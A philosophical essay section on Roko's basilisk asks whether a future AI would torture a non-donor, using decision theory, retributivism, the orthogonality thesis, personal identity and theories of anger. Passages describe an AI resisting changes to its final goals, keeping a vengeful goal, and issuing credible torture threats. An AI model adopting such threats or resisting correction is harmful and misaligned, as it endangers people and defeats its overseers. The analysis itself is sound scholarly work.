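An updateless Bob selects the policy of harming Alice only if she left nothing. Suppose that something goes wrong and he wakes up to find no money. A Bob who followed causal decision theory would spare her, but an updateless Bob harms her. When Alice read his code, she was reading what he would do in exactly this situation, and if his procedure led to mercy here, she would have known that she could safely keep her money. (Alice could have a policy too, and might do better to refuse whatever Bob's code contains.)

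This calculation combines two ideas that Soares and Fallenstein treat separately: choosing whole policies and counting what depends logically on the agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares explain logical dependence with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336. Bob and Alice's mental model of him are like the two calculators. In the version of functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent also chooses a whole policy, so for Bob and for the AI this version works the same way as the updateless theory.

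The same reasoning has a more attractive use in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Parfit. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't force him to pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. A man who follows causal decision theory knows that he would not pay after reaching safety, so he can't honestly say that he would, and she leaves him to die. A man who follows functional decision theory would pay, so he can honestly say that he would, and she drives him to the city.

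Many people who would be appalled by Bob think that the rescued man should pay. But the rescued man pays because his policy saved his life, while Bob harms Alice because his policy failed to get him any money. This difference changed Gauthier's mind about threats, but functional decision theorists don't think it matters in principle. They think the agent should already have counted the chance of having to carry out a failed threat as a disadvantage when it chose the policy.

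### The break-even point for Ann

Whether the policy is worth its costs depends on how much it changes what Ann does. As before, her gift is worth 0.001 units to the AI in advance and torturing her costs 0.0001. Suppose also that the AI has a 50% chance of coming into existence, and that Ann gives with probability 0.1 if it does not punish. Let *q* be the amount by which the policy of punishing raises that probability. The policy pays only if:

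0.001 × *q* > 0.5 × (0.9 − *q*) × 0.0001

The left side is the expected benefit, where 0.001 is the value of the gift and *q* is the extra chance of getting it. This side has no 0.5 because the 0.001 is already the value of a small increase in the AI's chance of existing.

The right side is the AI's expected loss from torturing Ann. The AI can torture her only if it exists, which has a probability of 0.5. (Her gift would raise this by one in a million, which is too little to matter here.) It tortures her only if she refuses. Without the policy she refuses with probability 0.9, and the policy reduces this to 0.9 − *q*. The last number, 0.0001, is how much the AI loses if it tortures her.

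Multiplying out the right side gives 0.000045 − 0.00005*q*. The policy therefore produces a net gain for the AI if 0.00105*q* is more than 0.000045, or *q* is above about 0.043 (4.3 percentage points). Ann's chance of giving would have to rise from 10% to more than about 14.3%. If it rose to 20%, the AI would gain 0.0001 units from the policy and lose 0.00004. If it rose only to 11%, the AI would gain 0.00001 units and lose 0.0000445, so it would do better without the policy.

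The break-even point moves a long way if the torture costs more or less than this:

| Cost to the AI of torturing Ann | Rise needed in her chance of giving |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 units | 0.45 percentage points |
| 0.0001 units | 4.3 percentage points |
| 0.001 units (as much as the gift is worth) | 30 percentage points |
| 0.01 units (ten times the gift) | 75 percentage points |

On these figures, the policy looks much better for an indifferent AI than for the benevolent one in Roko's argument. An AI that gives Ann's agony ten times as much weight as her gift would need a threat that moved her from probably refusing to giving 85% of the time.

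The quantity *q* measures only how much Ann's conduct depends on what the AI would really do, so fear alone does not count towards it. Suppose Ann reads about the basilisk and becomes so nervous that her chance of giving rises to 30%, but it would have risen just as much if the AI were never going to torture anyone. Then the policy of torture has gained the AI nothing, and *q* is zero. Since Ann has no code to read, *q* might be very small.

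The policy can produce a net gain only if the AI does this calculation with the probabilities from before Ann chose. If it uses what it knows by the time it can torture her, the result is a certain loss, as in the causal argument.

### An AI cannot commit itself before it exists

The AI cannot announce its rule to Ann in advance, the way the teacher could announce hers in September, before any pupil had been late. Replying to Gauthier's work on nuclear deterrence, Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour objected that his calculation makes sense only if earlier commitments guarantee that the country will carry out its threat. In the AI's case, the guarantee would have to come from its designers or from the way it makes decisions.

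Designers who wanted Ann's money could tell her, while she was still deciding, that they were building a machine to torture people who refused. This would be an ordinary threat, and they would have an ordinary reason to make it. (They could also make the machine want to punish for its own sake, and then it would need no further reason.) But if they start work after Ann has bought her kitchen, a policy of punishing gains neither them nor the AI anything. They would include one only by accident or because they reasoned like Bob.

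Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal reasoner would often rewrite itself into an agent that honours commitments. For example, if it were going to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, it would turn itself into a cooperator before the copying but not afterwards, because only the earlier change would also make the copy cooperate.

The same is true of predictions. A causal reasoner that rewrites itself on Monday can affect what people predict when they study it on Tuesday, but not what they predicted on Sunday. So it will honour predictions made after the rewrite and keep treating earlier ones as settled facts.

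Soares and Fallenstein illustrate how hard this is to change with the example of a blackmailer who has a copy of an AI's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million to stop it. He releases the virus only if the code makes him confident that the AI will pay. If the AI is a causal reasoner, it turns down a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. The blackmailer is studying the old code, which the rewrite cannot change, so the AI expects him to make the same decision either way. If he releases the virus, the AI would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. It might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since spending that and then paying the blackmailer would still leave it $1 million better off than refusing to pay.

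Ann formed her view of the AI before it existed, so the AI cannot change her prediction by rewriting itself, however early it does so. An AI that began as a causal reasoner might therefore bind itself to punish people who defy it in future, but it would not bind itself to punish Ann.

Choosing policies instead of acts would also not be enough to give the AI a reason to torture Ann. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal reasoner that chose policies would still pay the blackmailer in this case, because it would still regard his prediction as independent of its choice. The AI must also treat Ann's earlier prediction as depending on its present decision. A causal reasoner will not adopt that view by itself, so the AI would have to hold it from the beginning. The basilisk is therefore a danger only from some designs.

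### Objections to functional decision theory

Some philosophers think this way of deciding is mistaken. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), described a man who must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she expected him to take the right one. She left a note saying that she expected this, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The man can see the bomb, and he will never again meet anyone who could predict his choices. Under functional decision theory he should take the left box and burn, because people who would take the left box nearly always find it empty and save $100.

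MacAskill thought this plainly wrong, because someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one. By the same principle, the AI should leave Ann alone, since it knows that she refused and that torturing her will achieve nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered this kind of objection in a milder case, where a woman can see $1,000 in one transparent box and $1 million in another. A predictor put the $1 million there only if she expected that the woman, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000. Under functional decision theory, the woman leaves it even though she could take both. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by pointing out that 99 out of 100 people who would take the extra $1,000 find the other box empty, so they never get the chance to take both sums. A defender can say the same about the bomb. Someone who would take the left box saves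 $100 almost every time and burns to death in about one case in a trillion trillion.

That is a good reason to want to be such a person, but Lewis and Parfit had already denied that it makes the later act rational, and MacAskill can say the same. The defence is also less comforting in Ann's case. If the policy raised her chance of giving to 20%, it would be worthwhile, but she would still refuse 80% of the time, so an AI that followed the policy would usually, not rarely, carry out the useless punishment.

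Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), gave a counterexample even closer to the basilisk, because its agent also wants to have come into existence. A man is deciding whether to have children and is sure they would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant remaining childless, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under functional decision theory he should have children. Schwarz objected that the man already exists, and that a causal decision theorist in his place would have a better life.

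A functional decision theorist can answer that this comparison leaves out the people who were never born because their fathers reasoned differently. Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether the man should still care about a risk he knows he has escaped. The AI would have to care about such a risk too, since it would be torturing Ann to secure an existence it already has.

MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm, and functional decision theory depends on such facts. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related problem as the theory's main drawback. The agent has to work out what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it must give, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Nobody has a satisfactory general method for doing this. Yudkowsky and Soares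 regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about claims that may turn out to be contradictions, and ordinary people can think about how others will predict them.

The gap hardly matters for Bob and Alice, because she has his exact code and her prediction would change if his procedure gave a different answer. But Ann has only a general idea of a powerful machine that might not yet have a designer. Functional decision theory does not yet include a method for working out how her thoughts would have differed if that machine's decision had been different, so the AI cannot calculate *q*.

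## The view that punishment can be a final goal

An AI that wanted Ann to suffer as an end in itself would not need to work out how her thoughts depended on its decision. The causal argument against torturing her assumes that the AI has no such wish, and it fails without that assumption. Torturing Ann can't get the AI the gift she withheld, but it can cause her pain. If the AI values her pain at 0.01 units and loses 0.0001 units by torturing her, then torture has the best expected effects, and causal decision theory recommends it.

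Every chain of instrumental reasons ends in a final goal, which the agent wants for its own sake. An agent could want punishment in this way, even when it serves no further purpose, just as a concert-goer wants to hear the music.

### Kant's island

Retributivists think that retribution is enough to justify a punishment. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant imagines a people living on an island who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world while one murderer is still in prison. Kant held that they must execute him before they leave, so that everyone gets "what his deeds deserve". The execution can't protect the island's society or uphold its laws, because both are about to disappear. Kant nevertheless thought that if the islanders spared the man, they would share the guilt for his crime.

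Duindam notes in *How can punishment be justified?* that the example made Kant notorious as an extremely unforgiving thinker. It is a clear case of a reason to punish that does not depend on any later benefit. But Kant would have condemned Roko's AI. He held that a court may never punish someone merely as a means to some other good, and Roko's AI would punish Ann as part of a scheme to raise money. Kant also insisted that even an execution must not involve mistreatment that could turn "the humanity in the person suffering it into something abominable". Duindam takes this to rule out torture even for the worst offenders. Kant added that nobody may punish out of hatred.

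### Moore's defence of retribution

Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher and the best-known modern retributivist, holds that it is good in itself for the guilty to get what they deserve, and that their guilt is a sufficient reason to punish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) supports this view with a test case. A judge has to sentence a man for rape. An illness has since left the man unable to commit violence, and he has enough money to live without stealing. The judge could let him relax on a tropical island, provided that he regularly visits a prison there to be filmed in prison clothes. The films would convince the public that he was suffering, and so would deter other people as well as a real sentence would. Many people still think this would be unjust.

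The judge's films are like the fake recording that would satisfy an AI with an audience. A fake would not satisfy a retributive AI, which would want Ann to suffer whether or not anyone was watching.

Moore argues that most people share the judgement about the rapist and that there is no good reason to distrust it. Critics suspect that the judgement is only disguised vindictiveness. Moore replies by imagining that he had committed a horrible crime. He hopes that he would "feel guilty unto death" and would welcome punishment, and he thinks it condescending to judge other offenders by a lower standard. But people can reasonably demand things of themselves that others have no right to impose, and guilt might be enough without punishment. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects the idea that anyone's suffering could be good in itself, calling it "morally repugnant".

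Moore accepts that the drawbacks of a punishment can outweigh its value, particularly for minor wrongs. Human governments have to pay for courts and prisons, so a weak wish for retribution often has little effect. A singleton that didn't mind causing pain would have hardly any such costs, so even a weak wish might lead it to punish people.

*The Intrinsic Good of Justice* also argues, against Moore, that a punishment can be just in the retributivist's sense and still be morally wrong. A judge should take this objection seriously, but predicting what an AI will do requires knowing whether it wants retribution, which it might even if it ought not to.

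### Whether Ann would deserve it

A retributive AI would have a reason to punish Ann only if it thought she had done something wrong. The clearest cases for retribution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are crimes such as murder and rape, in which someone knowingly violates another person's important rights. Ann did not do this when she spent her own money on a kitchen.

The best case against her would be that she is like someone who walks past a drowning child. Suppose the AI would save eight billion lives, and her gift would have raised the chance of this by one in a million. On average, her refusal would lead to 8,000 deaths, which seems far worse than ignoring one child. But the AI came into existence without her money, so nobody died because she refused. Retributivists disagree about whether the actual outcome affects what a person deserves.

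Ann may also have had an excuse. A man who takes someone else's computer because he honestly and reasonably believes it is his does not deserve punishment. Ann might have believed, just as reasonably, that her money would make no difference or that the AI would be dangerous, and if the AI tortures her for refusing, that proves she was right about the danger.

Even if Ann did something seriously wrong, endless torture would be out of proportion to it. Retributivists generally hold that a punishment must match the wrong, and for Kant this depended on the offender's "inner wickedness" as well as on the harm. If someone blamed Ann for all 8,000 deaths and wanted fifty years of torture for each, the torture would still have to stop after 400,000 years. Some Christian defenders of hell argued that a sin against an infinite God deserves infinite punishment. An AI might reason similarly if it thought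 Ann had put an endless future at risk, but it would have to ignore how little she knew and could have done.

A retributive AI would also choose different victims from the AI in Roko's argument, because people can deserve a punishment they could not have foreseen. A burglar can deserve prison even if he has never heard of prison, as long as he knows he is stealing. Similarly, someone who understood that the AI could save billions of lives and deliberately obstructed it might be a target, even if she had never heard Roko's argument.

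These points make it hard to defend torturing Ann on any familiar retributivist theory. They don't prove that an AI would leave her alone, because an AI could want people like her to suffer without having a defensible theory of what they deserve. Illiberal people and organisations also have ideas about which wrongs call for punishment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and those ideas can differ greatly from liberal ones.

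### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence does not protect against bad goals. If so, a superintelligence's intelligence would not by itself prevent it from having punishment as a final goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Someone can use that skill to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

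Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, for instance, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also left open whether some goals are irrational. Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. That indifference may well be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could be excellent at planning while wanting everyone who bought a kitchen instead of donating to suffer forever.

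The thesis is that such an AI is possible, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people tend to infer the second claim from the first. Ann's torture is only one of countless things that an AI might want, so the thesis gives no reason to expect that goal in particular. Bostrom's own remarks make the goal seem less likely. He thought that evolution might have led an intelligent social species from another planet to resent free-riders, who benefit from others' efforts without contributing, but that an artificial mind need not care about them at all.

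### Whether a superintelligence would become moral

Some philosophers think that greater intelligence would improve an AI's goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to given goals, from general intelligence. They argue that people who fear superintelligence use the first meaning when they claim it could have any goal and the second when they claim it would escape human control. In their view, a generally intelligent AI should be able to ask whether its goals are sensible, since humans can. Peter Railton adds that learning to notice what matters morally may be closely connected with learning to understand the world in other ways. He cites the mental deficits of psychopaths as evidence.

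Other critics make related claims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls a complete separation between intelligence and values unrealistic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that language models already show a good deal of moral understanding. When its author asked a language model whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, the model refused.

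Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and still not want to follow their recommendations. It might also be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. If it wants paperclips, it will get fewer of them if it stops wanting them. An AI that wants Ann to suffer would likewise expect her to suffer less if it stopped wanting that.

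A stronger argument for a moral superintelligence, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, depends on three claims about morality:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

If all three claims are true, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and would be motivated to do it. *Against Coercion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about any AI that is a genuine moral agent, and adds that it would adopt the objective values even if its designers wanted something else. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

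Dung answers that the third claim concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. People who accept the claim don't deny that a professor could know everything about ethics and feel no inclination to behave well. They say that he doesn't really mean it when he calls something wrong. The claim therefore doesn't rule out an AI that says torture is wrong and then tortures Ann. It implies only that the AI's moral judgement wasn't sincere.

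Dung's reply counters the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but does not rule out the weaker claim that it probably would be. He admits that nobody knows whether an AI could learn the full range of human skills while being trained towards any arbitrary goal. His evidence that skill and goals are independent comes mainly from systems that learn to maximise a score, such as the points in a video game. Those systems can become very good at pursuing a pointless score, but a game requires a much narrower range of skills than the world does.

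Moral understanding would prevent the punishment only if the punishment were wrong. If Kant and Moore are right about retribution, a perfectly moral AI might want to punish murderers who could no longer hurt anyone. It would still leave Ann alone, because she deserves nothing close to endless torture.

### Retribution in humanity's extrapolated values

Even an AI designed to do what humanity wants could end up wanting retribution, because many humans want it. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. This proposal does not explicitly exclude retribution, and people might still want the guilty to suffer under those conditions. Moore thinks that people would still want this after careful reflection.

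Yudkowsky's 2004 definition makes this less likely. It is based on what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were", and many people wish they were less vengeful. Learning more might also weaken the desire for retribution, for example if people came to believe that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment. Finally, the AI is supposed to act only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that people's moral disagreements would disappear if they had more knowledge and time to think. If that is right, people would still disagree about retribution, and the AI would have no shared wish for it to carry out.

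If some wish for retribution did survive, murderers and torturers would have more to fear from it than Ann. Very few people think anyone deserves torture for not donating to AI research, and almost no one alive has donated.

### Fanatics in control of the AI

A superintelligence might instead obey a small group of people with much crueller values. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people. It is easy to agree with a survey statement, and few of these people would build a hell if they had the chance. But a dictator with a superintelligence could build one without many people agreeing with him.

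A comment under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason of their own to make anyone suffer forever. Conquerors might also be open to compromise or to reconsidering their values. Fanatics tend to regard doubt as evil, so they would be less likely to let the AI question its goals.

Most fanatics would want to punish heretics or political enemies and would have no interest in Ann. She would be in danger only if they thought that everyone had a duty to help create the AI and regarded those who refused as traitors. According to Athenian tradition, the lawgiver Solon punished neutrality with a law that took citizenship away from anyone who joined neither side in a civil conflict. A movement that saw the creation of AI as a struggle for the survival of humanity might similarly want to punish Ann for not helping.

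### Builders who want the threat to be real

An AI might become vengeful by accident during training, but people could also make it vengeful on purpose. A group building a superintelligence might need money and engineers, and fear that a rival group will finish first. It could then announce that its machine will torture everyone who could have helped and didn't. To keep the machine from later deciding that torture wastes resources, the group could give it the final goal of punishing these people.

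Bostrom described a similar use of final goals. An agent might have trouble making deals because others don't trust it to keep its word. It could solve this by adopting a final goal of honouring its commitments and letting others check that it had adopted that goal. The agent would then keep its promises even when doing so no longer served any other purpose. The frightened builders would be using a final goal in the same way, to make a threat credible.

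If Ann is alive at the time, this is an ordinary threat from living people to another living person, and they can send it to her in a letter. Neither she nor the machine needs an unusual decision theory. Ann can respond as people do to other threats, by paying or by asking the police to stop the project before the machine is finished.

The builders would have the usual reason to bluff, since they will no longer need Ann's money once the AI is running. So Ann should want evidence that they have installed the goal, but they may be unable to provide any before the AI is finished.

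Installing the goal would also be dangerous for the builders. The machine would have to decide who had helped enough, and it might decide that some of them had not. They might then be unable to correct it. Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. The plan is especially strange for a builder who fears the basilisk itself, since the surest way to avoid building a machine that tortures people is to leave out the goal of torturing them. If he fears that another group would install that goal, he would do better to try to stop the group than to copy it.

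People who died before the project began could never have received the builders' letter. The builders might still put them on the list of people to punish, perhaps to persuade the living that even death is no escape. This would make sense only if there were some way to punish the dead.

### Whether anyone can harm the dead

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to fear, because we no longer exist once it comes. If he was right, nothing an AI does after Ann's death can harm her, because nobody is there to be harmed.

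George Pitcher, in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), replied that events after a person's death can harm the person who was alive. Suppose that Ann spent years building up a charity and wanted it to last. If the AI destroys the charity after her death, it thwarts a wish that mattered to her while she was alive. This does not require the AI to change the past. As Pitcher pointed out, if the world were destroyed under the president after Ronald Reagan, it would be true during Reagan's own term that he was the second-to-last president. Joel Feinberg adopted much the same account in *Harm to Others* (1984).

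On this view, an AI could punish Ann after her death by disgracing her name or ruining her life's work. But she would never feel it, so to torture her, the AI would still need a copy of her.

### Whether a copy would be Ann

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a machine that scans a man on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers the man's life and feels as though he has just travelled. A newer machine scans the man without destroying him, so he can talk to his replica over a video link. The man and this replica are different people, since one could die while the other lived. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's memories, intentions and character, and that having this through a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. Many other philosophers think the replica is simply someone else.

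Retributivists think only the wrongdoer deserves punishment, so for them it is crucial whether the copy is Ann. If the copy is someone else, she has never refused to give anyone money. She only seems to remember refusing, because the AI gave her Ann's memories. The AI would be torturing an innocent person who came into existence a moment ago.

Parfit's view doesn't make the punishment easy to justify either. He thought people might deserve less punishment if their psychological connection to the offender was weaker. In his example, a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thought the old man might no longer deserve punishment. An AI that rebuilt Ann from letters and photographs would have to invent most of her mind, so the copy's connection to her might be much weaker than the old man's connection to his younger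 self.

A threat can work even if none of this is settled. When Ann decides what to do with her money, she only has to care what will happen to the copy. She might care because she expects to wake up as the copy. She might also think the copy will be someone else and feel sorry for her, just as a threat to a child can frighten a parent. If Ann is sure that copies are other people and doesn't care about them, the threat will not influence her, even if the copy really would be her.

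| | Ann cares beforehand about the copy | Ann does not care |
|---|---|---|
| **The copy would be Ann** | A threat could influence her, and the copy could deserve punishment | Only desert could apply |
| **The copy would be someone else** | Only a threat could work | Neither could apply |

An AI with a cruder goal might ignore whether Ann's copy is really Ann. If its builders had told it to inflict suffering on any mind that remembered refusing to help, it would torture the copy either way. It could also create a new person with a false memory of refusing, and torture her too.

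## The view that anger or spite could do it without any purpose

People sometimes hurt others or smash things without trying to achieve anything. A man alone in his car might shout at a driver who has already turned off the road, even though he knows it is too late for shouting to do any good. If a superintelligence could act like that, it might torture Ann even while fully accepting the causal argument that doing so would achieve nothing.

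### Acts in the grip of an emotion

Philosophers usually explain an action by a desire and a belief. John presses a light switch because he wants light and believes the switch will produce it. Rosalind Hursthouse argued in *Arational Actions* (1991) that some acts don't fit this pattern, such as kicking a door in anger or jumping up and down for joy. *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* quotes her three conditions for an arational act: the person does it intentionally, does not do it for a reason, and would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion.

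Suppose Jane gouges the eyes out of a photograph of Joan, whom she hates. She does it on purpose and wants to do it. The usual explanation of action also requires her to believe that the gouging is a means to something else she wants. Hursthouse thought any such belief would be absurd. Jane would have to think, for example, that holes in the picture would hurt Joan, and she doesn't.

Hursthouse did not count ordinary attacks on people as arational, as Scarantino and Nielsen (2015) point out in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*. She thought that someone who slaps a man in anger has a normal reason, because he wants to punish the man and believes that the slap will do it. By that standard, an AI that tortured the living Ann in a rage would also have a reason, because it would want to punish her as an end in itself, if only while the rage lasted.

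If Ann is dead, the comparison with the photograph is closer. Scarantino and Nielsen think that an emotion such as hatred is an urge to bring about a certain result, and that when something blocks the urge, it can shift to a substitute. A lioness bitten by her cub may attack a tree trunk. A man whose enemy has died may shoot at the enemy's car instead. If a copy of Ann would be a different person, an AI that tortured the copy because it could not reach Ann would be acting much like the man who shoots at the car, although the copy, unlike the car, could feel what was done to it.

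Michael Smith defended the usual pattern against Hursthouse by arguing that Jane does have a suitable belief, namely that she can gouge the photograph by doing what she is doing. He admitted that this explains very little unless we add that she hates Joan. Scarantino and Nielsen object that someone who felt no emotion could act on the same desire and belief, so the desire and belief cannot be what makes the act emotional. They also mention a father who shoots a vicious dog for attacking his daughter and keeps shooting long after it is dead. If he were shooting only because he wanted the dog dead, he would have stopped.

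Both sides agree that such acts happen but disagree about how to explain them. The father's case is more worrying for Ann, because he stays angry even when his anger can no longer achieve anything.

But outbursts are also hasty. Scarantino and Nielsen describe emotional acts as urgent and short-sighted, because the person uses only some of the information available. A human can kick a door on impulse but couldn't rebuild a dead woman's mind from her letters that way. A superintelligence might do the work in a second, and perhaps a second of rage would be enough to start it. For the torture to go on for centuries, however, the AI would have to stay angry, or calm down and not care enough to stop it.

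### Whether anger depends on a mistake

Aristotle thought that anger always includes a desire for revenge. As The History of Emotions Blog summarises his account, an angry person believes that someone has wronged them or a person they care about, feels pain at this, and wants the wrongdoer to suffer for it. On this view, even the man in the car wants revenge, although shouting won't get it for him.

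The philosopher Martha Nussbaum accepts most of this account and thinks it shows that anger is nearly always confused. Her article *Transitional Anger* (2015) calls anger irrational because it depends on either magical thinking or bad values, an argument she developed in her book *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). She holds that an angry person thinks "it would be a good thing if the wrongdoer suffered some bad consequences somehow" (quoted in *Calm down, you'll make it worse*, 2025). She then asks why this would be a good thing, and finds two answers.

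One idea behind revenge is that the wrongdoer's suffering makes up for the injury. Nussbaum considers this magical thinking, since payback "doesn't bring back the person who is dead", as she told the University of Chicago Magazine. The other is that the injury lowered the victim's standing, and suffering will lower the wrongdoer's. Revenge can do this, but Nussbaum thinks that people who want it care far too much about rank. She makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger. Thomason's review of *Anger and Forgiveness* quotes her description of its whole content: "How outrageous! Something must be done about this."

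If Nussbaum is right, a superintelligence should be free of the magical kind of anger. An agent that understands cause and effect better than any human would hardly think that making Ann suffer could get it the money she kept. Nussbaum's argument gives less reason to rule out anger about status, because that depends on bad values, which a very intelligent AI could still have. But a singleton has no rival whose rank it could envy, and it is hard to see how Ann insulted it by buying a kitchen.

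Even magical anger might persist despite a correct understanding of the world. Someone with a phobia of snakes can believe that a picture of a snake is harmless and still back away from it. A superintelligence with emotions like ours might similarly rage at Ann while knowing that nothing would come of it. Unlike people, it could probably rewrite the part of itself that produced the rage. It would do so if it regarded the rage as a nuisance that wasted resources, but if it was glad to be vengeful, it would keep the rage, and revenge would then be one of its final goals.

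Some defenders of anger deny that it contains any mistake. *Forgive and Forget*, a review in The New Rambler, argues that an angry person need not want later payback, because the anger is itself the payback, and its vehemence is meant to hurt the wrongdoer. That may be true of a quarrel between two people, but it cannot explain fury at the dead, who will never hear it.

The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a defence of anger that does cover the dead. In her essay *On Anger* (2020), she argued that anger is appropriate because someone did wrong. An apology or compensation may be welcome, but neither changes that fact, so a person who once had a reason to be angry has it forever. The causal argument is that punishing Ann is pointless because the past can't be changed, and Callard thought anger never has to end for the same reason. She did not find this comforting, since she also thought justified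 anger can corrupt the people who feel it.

If Callard is right, greater intelligence would not remove anger, because angry people may already see the facts correctly. But her argument covers only anger at a real wrong, and the case that Ann wronged the AI is weak. If the AI became angry only when someone had really wronged it, it would probably leave Ann alone. Otherwise, it might torture her, but it might just as well torture someone else.

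### Why people have tempers

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank explained in the 1980s how a temper can benefit the person who has it, even if each outburst is a loss. In an example from Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988), a man owns a $200 briefcase that an acquaintance would like to steal. If the owner goes to court, he will get the briefcase back but lose $300 in earnings. He is about to move to a distant city, so going to court would not deter future thefts. An owner who thinks only of money will let the matter drop, and a thief who knows this will take the briefcase.

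Now suppose the owner would be outraged and would happily lose a week's pay to see the thief in jail. If the acquaintance knows that, he will leave the briefcase alone. The owner never has to go to court, and he is better off than the sensible man.

A hot temper can save its owner money even if it sometimes fails to prevent a theft. Suppose a mild owner has a 20% chance of losing the briefcase in a given year, and a hot-tempered one has a 2% chance. The mild owner loses an average of $40 a year (20% of $200). The hot-tempered owner goes to court whenever someone steals the briefcase, so he loses an average of $6 a year (2% of $300). Each theft leaves him $100 worse off than if he had let the thief go, but over the years he still loses much less than the mild owner.

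Gauthier's case for carrying out a threat uses the same arithmetic, but the owner does not need Gauthier's theory. He has not chosen a policy, and once the thief has struck, he is too angry to care whether going to court is rational. On this account, natural selection gave people tempers because others gave way to their hot-tempered ancestors, and a person today can feel the anger without knowing that history.

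The arithmetic works only if other people can see the temper. If thieves could not tell the two owners apart, both would face the same 20% risk, and the hot-tempered one would lose $60 a year while the other lost $40. Frank therefore thought it important that emotions show in ways that are hard to fake, such as a flushed face. Shargel similarly argues in *An Enactive Account of Anger and Forgiveness* that visible anger discourages interference by showing that a person is ready to fight. The AI had no face when Ann made her decision, so she could not have seen anger in it.

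### Whether a machine would hit back

Humans have a temper because they evolved one, and an AI does not share that evolution. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined someone punching an AI on the nose. A human would raise his fists before he had time to think. Yudkowsky thought a young AI would only notice that something bad had happened and look for ways to stop it happening again, and that it might first think of standing somewhere else.

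If the AI knew more about people, it would work out that the man who punched it had meant to do damage, and it might ask him to stop wanting to. Punching back would not be an obvious move, because hurting a human does nothing in itself to repair or protect the AI. Yudkowsky compared it to changing one's shirt in response to a fire alarm. The AI would see a use in it only after learning that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Even then, it would hit back only when that served its other goals, since for a young AI, he wrote, "retaliation is not an instinct; retaliation is just another subgoal."

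His reason was that an instinct such as retaliation is a complex mechanism that evolved in humans over a very long time, and such mechanisms do not appear in computer programs by accident.

Resentment also requires a sense of having been personally attacked, and Yudkowsky thought that an AI might lack this too. He imagined an AI that controls a city's traffic, and a man who hates it and steals some of its memory. The AI would see that it had become worse at predicting traffic jams. It would have no particular reason to think of the theft as a personal attack, because its goals centre on traffic rather than on itself. Ann did even less than this man, since she took nothing from the AI.

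Yudkowsky considered whether an AI that can rewrite itself would give itself a temper. Humans need instant reactions because their brain cells work slowly, at around 200 steps a second by his figure. A computer that takes two billion steps a second loses almost no time by checking whether hitting back is worthwhile. Replacing the check with an instinct would save perhaps a thousandth of a second, but the AI would sometimes retaliate when this damaged its own goals. He concluded that it would almost certainly keep the check.

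He counted only speed as a benefit of instinct there. On Frank's account, the main benefit is that an agent known to skip the check can frighten people whom a more careful agent could not. An AI with rivals might therefore want a temper, if it could show them that it had one. But it would gain nothing from being angry with people who had made their decisions before it existed, so it could have a temper that did not extend to Ann.

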